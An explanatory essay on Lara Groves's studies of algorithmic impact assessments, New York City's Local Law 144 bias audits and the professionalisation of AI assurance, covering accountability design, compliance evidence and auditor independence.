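# Lara Groves on impact assessments, audits and public participation as ways to hold AI developers accountable

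## Groves's studies and the idea of accountability behind them

Lara Groves is a senior researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London and Brussels that studies how data and AI affect people and society. An undated profile from Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the US-based Aspen Institute, gives this post and also lists her as a member of a working group on AI for food security. She has an MSc in Democracy from University College London and was a technology policy consultant before joining the Ada Lovelace Institute.

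Hospitals use AI systems to read scans, and employers use them to sift job applications. The patients and applicants often have little means of finding out what a system does or of making its developers answer for it. Groves has led studies of impact assessments, audits and public participation, three of the remedies that researchers and governments have proposed.

### The tools

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is an examination of how an AI system might affect people and society, carried out before anyone uses the system. The argument for doing it this early is that developers can still change the design. Groves was lead author of the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), which came out of a partnership with the AI Lab of England's National Health Service (NHS). Impact assessments have long been used in environmental and financial policy. The most similar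 kind to an AIA is the data protection impact assessment, a legal requirement that deals with risks to individuals' privacy and that an organisation need not publish. An AIA also covers effects on whole groups, such as widening health inequalities. When the report appeared, the only AIA known to be in use was the Canadian government's, a questionnaire of about 60 questions for civil servants who build or buy such systems.

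An audit checks a system, or the policies and processes around it, against a measure, rule or standard. A technical audit might compare a system's outputs for men and women, while a compliance audit checks whether a company has taken the steps a regulation requires. In *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) calls for audits before a product reaches the market and repeatedly afterwards, because a hiring tool that looks fair in the laboratory may still discriminate when recruiters use it. She calls audits "necessary, but not sufficient" for accountability, since a developer can ignore a bad result.

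Impact assessments and audits are both forms of assurance. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) follows the British government in defining assurance as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Assurance also includes red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into producing harmful outputs. It can take place at any point in a system's life. Many people say "audit" when they mean assurance in general.

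Public participation differs from impact assessments and audits because it concerns who has a say rather than what gets measured. In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) use the term for methods that bring members of the public, with their ideas, beliefs and values, into the design and development of AI. A company can consult people at different stages, about an idea, a prototype or a finished product. Participation can also form part of an impact assessment or an audit.

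*Going pro?* (2025) classifies assessors by their ties to the company. In a first-party assessment the company examines itself, a second party works under contract to it, and a third party has no contract with it. The earlier studies use these terms more loosely. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) uses "third-party" for auditors whom employers hire under Local Law 144, a New York City law on automated hiring tools. Under the 2025 definition, those auditors are second parties. The later usage is more helpful because it shows who is paying.

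### An actor and a forum

In the NHS report, Groves and her co-authors define accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. They take this definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. The forum must be able to deliberate, ask questions, pass judgement and, where necessary, impose sanctions. They cite a 2021 paper by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues for this list of powers. Metcalf later worked with Groves on *Auditing Work*.

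Under this definition, a company that assesses its own product and files the result away has no forum. A panel of patients that can question a developer but cannot stop the project has only some of a forum's powers. Any accountability scheme therefore depends on who can question the developer, who can judge it and who can impose consequences, and these may well be different people.

Groves and her co-authors designed an accountability scheme for the National Medical Imaging Platform (NMIP), a large database of chest X-rays, MRI and CT scans that the NHS AI Lab was planning. Companies and researchers could apply to use the images for training and testing AI. The actor in the scheme is the applicant team, in practice someone like its principal investigator. The forum consists of patients and clinicians, the wider public, and a Data Access Committee, the NHS body that would grant or refuse access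 to the images. The Ada Lovelace Institute report sets out the scheme in seven steps.

1. The developers' own exercise. The applicants work through a template in a meeting of two to three hours, and a notetaker writes up the answers. They describe the system and the people it will affect, imagine the best and worst cases of its use, and judge how serious, urgent, detectable and reparable each harm would be. They also propose ways to reduce the harms. At this point they answer only to one another.

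2. Filtering. An administrator checks that the form is complete, and members of the committee with no conflict of interest read it. They can turn away a team that has skipped questions, written in jargon or described an unacceptable danger to patients or clinicians. The team answers to the committee.

3. Public workshop. The team presents its system to a group of patients and members of the public, who question its scenarios and may add harms that the developers missed. The team answers to the group, which can pass judgement but cannot refuse access.

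4. Synthesis. The team revises its template in the light of the workshop. An NHS rapporteur gives the committee a separate account, which the participants have checked, so a team that plays down their criticism runs a risk. The developers now answer to the participants in writing, and the committee can see how well they have done it.

5. Access decision. The committee reads the revised assessment against the rapporteur's account and votes. Where the two differ widely, it can send the team back for more work or refuse access. The team answers to the committee, and a refusal keeps the images out of its hands.

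6. Publication. The NHS AI Lab puts the completed assessment on a central website, with the name of someone on the team who will take questions. The committee reports its decisions within a month. Both the team and the committee therefore answer to the public, which can criticise them but has no formal power over either.

7. Revision. The team updates the assessment after any significant change to the system, and after two years in any case. If the committee has made revision a condition of continued access, the team answers to the committee again. Otherwise it answers only to whoever reads the new version.

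Throughout the process, patients and the wider public can question and criticise, but only the committee can impose a sanction, by withholding the data. The report describes members of the public as another "actor" in the chain. This seems to be a mistake by the report's own definition, because people who scrutinise and evaluate are a forum, though a weak one.

The order of the steps is also a compromise between accountability and the process's other goal, reflexivity, which means that developers examine their own assumptions and motives. Reflexivity favours self-assessment, because a team learns by doing the work itself, whereas accountability favours an outside assessor. Groves and her co-authors wanted both, so they let the developers go first and brought in other people afterwards. Nothing in the synthesis step guarantees a change to the product, as they admit, so a team could write up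 the participants' concerns faithfully and still build the same system.

The seven steps were a proposal for how a forum could work. In February 2022 the NMIP did not yet exist as a database, and trials of the assessment process were still to come. The report is a case study in building such a process, and it acknowledges that the evidence for AIAs was mostly theoretical or came from other fields, and that nobody yet knew whether they achieve their goals in practice.

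### The four studies

Groves is the first or lead author of all four main studies, and each rests on interviews.

| Study | Date | Co-authors | Question | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic impact assessment* | February 2022 | Jenny Brennan, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Aidan Peppin, Andrew Strait | How could an AIA work as a condition of access to NHS images? | 20 |
| *Going public* | 2023 | Aidan Peppin, Andrew Strait, Jenny Brennan | How do commercial AI labs understand and use public participation, and what gets in the way? | 12 |
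| *Auditing Work*, with its policy version *Code & conduct* | February and June 2024 | Jacob Metcalf, Alayna Kennedy, Briana Vecchione, Andrew Strait | What does a bias audit involve, what makes an audit regime effective, and what have auditors experienced? | 16 |
| *Going pro?* | July 2025 | Amy Winecoff, Miranda Bogen | What is AI assurance for, and what would a professional industry need in order to do it well? | 15 |

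The later two studies involved partners outside the Ada Lovelace Institute. Metcalf and Vecchione work at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and Winecoff and Bogen work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy and research organisation in Washington. The figure of 16 for the New York study comes from the research paper. In *Code & conduct*, Groves reports 15 interviews with 17 people in one place and 17 interviews with 15 people in another, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute also published its own version of *Going public* in December 2023. *Going pro?* appears to be Groves's most recent study.

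Besides conducting interviews, the team reviewed the literature and read the AI Lab's internal documents for the NHS report. For *Auditing Work*, they analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules for the New York law and searched the web for published audits. But most of the new findings in these studies come from conversations with between 12 and 20 people, which limits what the studies can establish.

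Small sets of interviews are good for showing how something works and where it can go wrong. In *Auditing Work*, one auditor reported that the city's guidance contained almost nothing about how to sample data, so an auditor acting in bad faith could pick the rows that gave a flattering result. One informed witness is enough to show that this gap exists, and no published audit would have revealed it. Finding out how many auditors exploit it would require a survey or an inspection. Similarly, an interviewee can report that a client took ethics more seriously after an audit, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the change the audit caused.

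The other difficulty is how the interviewees were selected. For *Going public*, Groves and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from AI companies and three outside experts, found through their known interest in the subject, the researchers' industry contacts and other interviewees' recommendations. These people were likely to know about any participation projects under way. Most could describe few at first hand, and the researchers infer that the industry probably makes little use of such methods. That inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because most interviewees did not feel equipped to report on their whole organisation, and a large company may run projects that its responsible-AI staff never hear about.

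The researchers sent 42 invitations for the New York study. Some auditors who had published audits under the law declined to take part, and the large management consultancies are missing because they were not doing audits under it at the time. Some of the authors had also commented on the draft rules as members of civil society organisations, so they already had a position on the law. None of this discredits the findings, and the authors disclose it, but the auditors' opinions of the law need some care because it creates work for them.

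A larger limitation is that none of the four studies mentions interviews with patients or job applicants, the people to whom accountability is supposedly owed. The interviewees were developers, auditors, clinicians, officials and researchers, so readers learn only second-hand what patients and applicants would want from an assessment, or whether they would trust one.

### Three conditions

Three conditions for accountability recur across these studies: something must compel companies to submit to assessment, the assessor must be independent of the company, and the people a system affects must have a way to contribute. Groves has not presented the three together as a thesis, and the studies do not cover them equally.

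Groves and her co-authors come closest to stating this idea of accountability in the conclusion of the Ada Lovelace Institute's NHS report. They argue that meaningful accountability depends on an external forum that can pass judgement on an assessment. Standardised documents open to public scrutiny help make that possible, as does participation, which brings in lived experience and a wider range of views. The external forum corresponds to the independent assessor, and participation to the contribution of affected people. Public documents are an extra requirement, without which outsiders would have little to judge. The passage does not mention compulsion, perhaps because it was already part of the NHS design, in which a team that wanted the images would have had to go through the assessment.

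## Legal mandates and what can stand in for them

### Access to data in place of a law

In 2022 no UK law required developers to complete an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), so the designers of the NHS scheme made access to the images conditional on completing one. Groves and her co-authors point out in the Ada Lovelace Institute report that earlier proposals for AIAs had relied on legislation or independent assessors.

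The Data Access Committee could deny a project NHS data but could not stop the project. A company it turned away could look for scans elsewhere, so the committee's leverage depended on how scarce the data was. Withholding data gives no leverage when a developer needs nothing from a public body, as when an employer buys a CV-sifting tool off the shelf. Groves and her co-authors accept that the committee, the central publication of assessments and the central funding of public workshops would not transfer directly to every other setting. They expect the template and the exercises to transfer more easily.

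Such a scheme is quick to set up because it doesn't rely on legislation, but that also means a health service short of money could easily drop it.

The trials planned in 2022 should have shown whether the arrangement worked. Two years later, in *Auditing Work*, Groves and her co-authors suggest supplementing audits with impact assessments and cite the NHS design, but they give no results from it. It is unclear whether the trials took place or whether the NHS ever opened the platform. The case for data access as a substitute for law is therefore based only on the design.

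### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City chose to legislate. Laurie Cumbo and 17 other council members introduced *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which Cumbo hoped would curb unjust hiring practices. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and, after two delays, began enforcing them in July 2023.

The duty to audit applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to fill jobs or decide promotions in the city. Remote jobs count if the worker reports mainly to a New York office. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling or something similar, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's rules, a tool meets the second condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion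 reached by other means.

The test therefore depends on how people use the software as much as on what the software does. Suppose two firms buy the same CV-scoring tool. One has to commission an audit because it rejects everybody who scores below 60. The other doesn't need one because it shows the score to a recruiter, who gives it no more weight than experience or references.

That firm must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

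If 200 men and 200 women apply for a job and the tool advances 100 of the men and 60 of the women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law at work, usually treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. To meet this rule of thumb, known as the "four-fifths rule", the tool would have to advance at least 80 women.

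Local Law 144 sets no threshold. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Once it has published the 0.6, the employer can keep using the tool under this law, although federal discrimination law still applies. In June 2025 the department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, described the law to council members as a ban on using a tool that has not had a bias audit within the past year (Mayuga, 2025, *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce*).

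The impact ratio also doesn't measure how well a tool finds suitable people, as one interviewee complained in Groves and colleagues' *Going pro?*. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to a perfect 1.

An employer that breaks the rules faces a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city added this penalty schedule in August 2022 through the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022). In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. But the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, and fines per applicant could be far higher.

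### Why Groves and her co-authors judge that it failed

In *Auditing Work*, Groves and her co-authors conclude that the law fell far short of creating an audit regime that protects job applicants. Much of their criticism concerns employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them. Nobody outside the firm can see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, and jobseekers have no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

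Civil society groups had predicted this. In the public comments that Groves and her co-authors analysed, they repeatedly asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" wording because employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the wording stayed. Interviewees who knew how the law came about blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers.

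The companies that build and sell the tools have no duties under the law, even though they usually hold the data an auditor needs and are the only ones able to fix a biased model. In *Code & conduct*, Groves attributes this gap to lobbying, which moved the obligation from vendors to employers. *Auditing Work* attributes it mainly to jurisdiction, since the city can regulate employers within its boundaries but not software companies based elsewhere. Both explanations may be true, but they point to different remedies. If jurisdiction is the obstacle, a state or national law could reach the vendors, but such a law would also be open to lobbying.

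The city keeps no central register of audits either. Employers post them on their own websites, so nobody can reliably count them or compare employers. Although New York's department has a law to enforce, it cannot make an employer stop using a tool whose audit shows bias, so an applicant who suspects discrimination has to go to court. The NHS committee, by contrast, could have denied a company access to the data without any legislation.

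The law even gives employers a reason not to publish. The EEOC or a rejected applicant's lawyer can use an audit with a ratio of 0.6 as evidence, and a discrimination case can cost much more than the city's fines. One interviewee with experience at a vendor told Groves, "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight." Some auditors said their clients were waiting to see whether the city would enforce the penalties.

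The researchers found 19 published audits around the time the law came into force. Five came from vendors, which the law did not cover and which had presumably published them to attract customers. That leaves 14 from employers, although the discussion in *Auditing Work* refers to 19 employers. In *Code & conduct*, Groves compares some 20 audits with New York's roughly 200,000 employers. This comparison makes compliance look worse than the evidence can show, because most of those employers may never have used such a tool.

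### What later checks found

Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance more systematically. Many of the people who wrote *Auditing Work* also worked on this study, so it is not an independent test of that paper's conclusions. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a determined jobseeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

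The sample leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the researchers drew it from a list to which they had added employers already known to have published an audit. The 5% rate may therefore be too high for employers in general. But the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. An employer without a visible audit might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit somewhere obscure, sent its notices by email, or kept a bad result private. Only some of these are breaches, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. Researchers can therefore count the employers that have complied but cannot work out how many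 have not, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. That could mean that the definition is too narrow, that employers are taking advantage of it, or that few of these firms use such tools.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that contained ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hide bad results, but their figures are what one would expect if employers did.

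A separate team, including researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union, later analysed all the audit reports it could find (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). *Auditing the Audits* covers 44 reports containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. The results also show that some employers publish unflattering audits.

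Gerchick and colleagues were more troubled by the quality of the data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and the ratios excluded these applicants. To estimate the possible effect, they calculated how much a group's selection rate could change if every applicant with missing details belonged to that group. If *n* known members of the group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

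If the invented case above also included 100 applicants of unknown sex, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 20% (60 ÷ 300) to 53% (160 ÷ 300). If the men's rate stayed at 50%, the impact ratio would lie between 0.4 and about 1.07, so an employer could no longer tell from the audit whether its tool puts women at a serious disadvantage or at none. When Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. Under a milder one, in which the missing applicants resemble the known ones, the figure was 28%.

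The rules allow an audit to use "test data" when an employer has too few real hiring records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one of them, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Audits are required every year, but the researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They knew of no enforcement action by the city.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department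 had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

These findings make the low number of complaints hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. Jobseekers may have been content or may not have noticed the tools, but it now seems possible that some complained without result.

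The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, and DLA Piper both expect stricter enforcement as a result. Neither source is neutral, since DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which did the audits behind a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection. In January 2026 DLA Piper was still telling employers what to expect and reported no new penalties.

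The department's most significant promise was to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Better handling of complaints and closer reading of published audits would not address null compliance, because neither reveals what employers that publish no audit are doing. A demonstration could reveal this, but Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, so it may need the employer's consent to see one.

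### Too onerous, or a useful first attempt?

Vendors and hiring platforms, by contrast, told the department that the law was too broad and too burdensome, and one vendor objected to having to give candidates ten days' notice. The small number of audits makes it hard to believe that the law was so burdensome in practice, since most employers seem to have avoided the burden easily.

Some evidence supports the industry's side, though. According to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), certain New York employers stopped using the tools altogether, even without enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether this counts for or against the law depends on the tools. Applicants gained if the tools were biased, but lost if the tools were fairer than the recruiters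 who replaced them, whom the law does not subject to audits.

Several auditors defended the law as a start. "Without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better," said one who helps companies prepare for audits. Groves and her co-authors call it an "admirable first attempt" in the preprint of *Auditing Work* and credit it with some changes inside companies. One auditor's clients began to think about responsible AI and to keep a single document describing each system. Another said such a document helped ordinary staff see that they could have a say in how their company used AI. The law also gave auditors a standard test, which few other policies had.

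These gains are plausible, but better habits inside a company don't necessarily make hiring fairer. The pancake argument also depends on later lawmakers learning from the first attempt. Groves wants them to give regulators the power to inspect companies and demand documents, enough staff to use that power, and penalties too large for a company to treat as a cost of doing business. *Auditing Work* also recommends a central register and, where jurisdiction allows, duties for vendors.

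### Regulation and market forces

By July 2025, when *Going pro?* appeared, such laws looked less likely. Britain's prime minister was pressing regulators to support growth, and the country's proposed AI bill was in doubt. In the United States, congressional leaders had tried and failed to impose a ten-year ban on states making AI policy. Groves and colleagues asked people working in AI assurance what else might lead companies to have their systems assessed.

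Their interviewees overwhelmingly named regulation and market forces. One wanted compulsory annual audits from 2027, arguing that companies that expect a yearly inspection will put their affairs in order beforehand. Two doubted that companies had enough reason to submit to assessment without regulation and legal liability. Another worried about badly designed rules, and thought the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms, set such demanding terms that the work had gone to the four biggest accountancy and consulting firms.

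The market case rests largely on buyers. A bank that wants a chatbot built on another company's model also wants to know that the chatbot won't cause legal trouble, so it can make an assessment a condition of the contract. One interviewee's consulting firm had asked a supplier to obtain certification. This was hard work, but it allowed the supplier to sell to the firm's competitors too. The arrangement resembles the NHS scheme, except that the developer gains a contract instead of images, and it could reach many companies that have no interest in public data.

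Some of this market pressure, however, comes indirectly from the law. The interviewee who thought that large companies would want assurance even where nobody required it said this was because they feared exclusion from the European market under the EU's AI Act and fines from financial regulators.

The report's main example of market forces is the three-point seatbelt, which a Volvo engineer designed in 1959. Volvo waived its patent rights and ran crash tests to prove the belt's value, and other manufacturers adopted it. But British law required manufacturers to fit belts from 1965 and drivers to wear them from 1983, so legislation was responsible for much of the belt's adoption and use. Groves and colleagues also discuss Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that cheated emissions tests. A government agency exposed the fraud in 2015.

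They themselves warn that market demand may be too weak or scattered to sustain a profession. Demand for third-party assurance has lagged behind supply. They also cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools already need certification before they go on sale. People who believe that have little reason to favour a company that gets certified voluntarily.

*Going pro?* marks a change in what Groves recommends. In 2024 she urged governments to adopt independent auditing regimes. None of the seven recommendations in *Going pro?* calls for compulsory audits, and one is that the industry, in the absence of regulatory pressure, should explain how assurance serves clients' business needs. The later report has different co-authors and focuses more narrowly on building an assurance profession, so the omission does not necessarily mean that Groves has changed her mind.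 The interviewees' doubts about regulation were mostly about whether governments would introduce it, and the report still treats enforcement as necessary when assurance fails.

*Going pro?* does not address the main lesson from New York either. Employers there had a commercial reason to publish good audits and withhold bad ones, and weak enforcement let them do so. A voluntary market would leave companies the same choice, without the threat of a fine. Companies with sound products might choose to prove it, but those with something to hide could decline.

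## Who does the assessing, and how independent they are

A company that submits to assessment can still influence the result if it does the assessing itself or chooses the assessor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's NHS design combines self-assessment with outside judgement. Groves and her co-authors cite research on environmental and fiscal impact assessments that had stressed the importance of an independent assessor, but most proposals for algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) relied on developers assessing themselves.

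### Canada's questionnaire and the NHS committee

Canada's AIA is compulsory for the federal government but relies mainly on self-assessment. Officials fill in a questionnaire, ranking each of a system's effects on people's rights, health and economic interests and on the environment from little or none to very high. The tool weights these rankings to produce a final score, and the department publishes the completed form on a government website.

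Outsiders can criticise the department's published answers but have no power to reject them. Few Canadian assessments had been published by early 2022. The NHS report gives the number as four in one place and three in another.

For the National Medical Imaging Platform, Groves and her co-authors gave the power of rejection to the Data Access Committee. They proposed at least 11 members. The chair would come from an independent institution and the deputy from a patients' rights or civil society organisation. The committee would also include two social scientists and one specialist each from biomedical science, computer science, and law and data ethics. Patients and the NHS AI Lab would have two seats each.

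The committee would decide whether it agreed with a team's best, worst and most likely scenarios, and whether a patient would find the plans for reducing harm reasonable. It could deny access to a team that had done the assessment badly or whose project was legally or ethically unacceptable, and it could withdraw access later. The designers hoped that its decisions would build up into something like case law on common benefits and harms.

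Only two members would come from the Lab, but the committee would still be an NHS body. Groves and her co-authors acknowledge that it might face political pressure to favour certain decisions, or might put the wider aims of the NHS first. Political pressure would probably have favoured approval, because government policy was to give AI developers access to health data. They write that an independent third party would ideally examine the assessments. But their design is inconsistent about independence, because they argue that a body separate from both the applicants and the NHS should run the public workshops, and then give the job to the NHS AI Lab.

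Another worry was whether the new committee would have the right expertise. Similar committees already control access to other health data, including COVID-19 patient records at University College London Hospital, and research suggests that they mostly discuss privacy and the rights of the individuals the data describes. The new committee would have had to judge effects on society as well. There was not yet an agreed standard for a good AIA, so the committee would have had little to measure each one against.

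Most developers would never come before such a committee. Companies that need an environmental impact assessment can hire from an established market of consultants, but no such market existed for AIAs in 2022. Groves and her co-authors therefore accept that some companies may have to run their own assessments for now, although this removes most of the independence.

### What New York's auditors do

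In New York, Local Law 144 did create a market, for bias audits. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the hiring tool or in the employer's success, but it does not require any qualification. *Auditing Work* found people doing four different jobs under it:

- preparing clients for an audit, for example by helping them collect and organise their data
- carrying out the audit and writing the report
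- advising clients on how to fix the problems
- certifying that somebody has conducted an audit properly.

Some firms had more than one role. Two interviewees carried out audits and also certified audits, which would be a problem if a firm ever certified its own.

Interviewees disagreed most sharply over whether an auditor may also give advice. Two who prepared clients for audits thought not, so they refused to call themselves auditors. One said that "nothing that an auditor does should be taken as advice". They thought an auditor should assess a system once, grade it and leave. They also said that broader consulting on responsible AI paid better than helping with audits, so their strict view of the auditor's role cost them little income.

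An interviewee from a law firm saw no conflict between advising a client and being independent under the law. Two others pointed out that financial auditors have much less freedom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law of 2002, forbids them to sell certain other services to the companies they audit. Many of the New York auditors already had a relationship with the companies they audited. Two interviewees thought the fee itself might compromise an auditor's independence.

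One hiring platform had asked the city to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. The city refused, but some employers did early audits in-house, interpreting the rules loosely so that another department counted as independent.

There is a reasonable argument for auditors working closely with clients, though. One auditor needed clients to improve how they managed their data "in order for me to be able to do a better audit". An auditor who keeps a distance from a client with chaotic records may stay independent but have only bad data to analyse. Several interviewees thought a more flexible approach to independence would make audits more effective.

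### Who controls the data

Auditors depended on other people for almost everything they analysed. Vendors were reluctant to release hiring records because they contained sensitive information or might reveal how the software worked. Two auditors said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. The auditor who favoured working closely with clients had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data.

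One auditor also found some employers "frugal" with their data until the first results suggested a problem, after which they handed over everything. More data usually makes for a better audit, but a client that has seen a bad result also has a reason to look for data that will improve that result.

The auditor who argued for closeness to clients also gave the warning, described earlier, that it would be easy to pick rows of data that produced excellent results. This person had no wish to cheat, but the two remarks together show that even when a client's cooperation improves the data, somebody else still has to check which data the auditor used.

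This auditor also objected to how the city's formula chooses a comparison group. Analysts of discrimination traditionally decide which groups to protect before they look at the data. New York's formula instead compares each group with whichever one the tool selected most often. A dishonest auditor can therefore influence the result by choosing rows that change the comparison group as well as the selection rates.

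Missing data can cause errors even when everyone is honest. The rules prohibit auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but some inferred it from names. One client had no records of sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half female. If a tool advances 160 of 400 applicants, and the auditor assumes that women make up half of the applicants and half of those advanced, the selection rate is 80 ÷ 200, or 40%, for both sexes. The impact ratio is then 1 even if the tool favored one sex.

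### Proposals for overseeing auditors

*Auditing Work* recommends that governments set standards for auditors, and suggests a supervisory body modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors. An ombudsman could handle complaints. In *Code & conduct*, Groves also proposes a public register of certified auditors, like the one kept by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. She wants the law to limit how close auditors can be to the companies they audit and to keep the four jobs separate.

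One firm could put a client's records in order, and another that had no part in that work could do the audit. This would partly satisfy the auditor who wanted to work more closely with clients, but the client would have to pay both firms.

*Auditing Work* asks for legal protection for auditors who use software to collect data from websites. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to computer systems a crime, and collecting data this way may also break a site's terms of service. Legal protection would mainly help researchers who test a system without the company's permission, and would do little for an auditor waiting for a vendor's hiring records.

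Groves proposes legally requiring companies to supply the data to those auditors. She also suggests that vendors could host secure, shared stores of data for employers that have too little of their own. Vendors would then control the evidence about their own products, so a regulator would need to check that it was complete.

### Skills, standards and certificates

In *Going pro?*, Groves and colleagues asked what would turn AI assurance into a profession. Their interviewees agreed that it requires technical, legal and risk-management skills. Hardly anyone has all three in depth, so most interviewees thought a team should do the work. Some assessments also need social scientists because, as one interviewee said, "you cannot code for a world you don't understand." For example, someone who understands how discrimination works in the housing market is better placed to design a fairness test for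 software that allocates homes.

Several interviewees thought standards would help assessors stay independent. Without a published standard, an assessor has to decide case by case what is acceptable, and may find it hard to show that the decision was objective. A standard also lets a customer or regulator compare two systems.

Interviewees worried that assessors would check only what a standard covers. They criticised ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, because it often requires only that a process exists. A company can comply with some of its criteria by doing almost nothing or by doing an enormous amount. One auditor said you could "build a Walmart" in the gap between the two. Some interviewees would accept imperfect standards to get started. Others feared that weak standards would turn assurance into a formality and damage its reputation.

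Nearly all of them saw some value in certifying assessors, but they disagreed about who should do it. Many nominated their own organisation, and several did the same when asked who should write the standards. They generally wanted a government or national accreditation scheme to support certification, and one suggested the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which already accredits medical laboratories. Two wanted regulators to be able to act against certified assessors who broke professional norms.

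A client may not learn much from an assessor's certificate. One interviewee said some "just look nice" while others reflect real ability, and it is hard to know which is which. Experienced assessors have little reason to get one, so a certificate could become a sign of inexperience. Certificates can also go out of date quickly. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which can act on their own, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

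Groves and colleagues recommend certifying assessors in separate tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and law, with people adding tracks as their careers develop. This is a sensible way to address competence, but a competent assessor can still be reluctant to upset a client.

### Independence when the client pays

*Auditing Work* cites research from other fields (including the 2013 paper *Customer-driven misconduct*) suggesting that third-party audits tend to be better than audits by internal teams or by assessors under contract. This evidence counts against New York City's arrangement, in which auditors work under contract to employers.

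Making auditing a certified profession could give these auditors more reason to resist pressure from clients. A certified auditor asked for a more favorable report could point to the professional standard, and would risk losing the certificate by giving in. But this works only if somebody enforces the standard and clients need a certified auditor. In a voluntary market, a client that finds a certified auditor too strict can hire an uncertified one.

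Groves and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that professional norms "may erode under market pressures to deliver quickly or satisfy client demands". They say the industry also needs external standards and formal accountability. Yet they advise assessors to appeal to clients' business needs, an approach that depends on assessors being close to their clients. An assessor might first test whether a product does what its maker promises, build a relationship, and raise wider risks later.

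That advice is hard to reconcile with the limits Groves proposed in 2024 on closeness between auditors and companies, although she meant those for audits required by law. Where assessors have to persuade companies to hire them, following the advice may be the only way to get started. But an assessor who hopes to keep a client has a reason to play down the wider risks.

In financial auditing, too, the company under audit pays the auditor. American rules reduce this conflict of interest by restricting what else the auditor can sell to the company and by putting a supervisor over the auditor, but they do not remove it.

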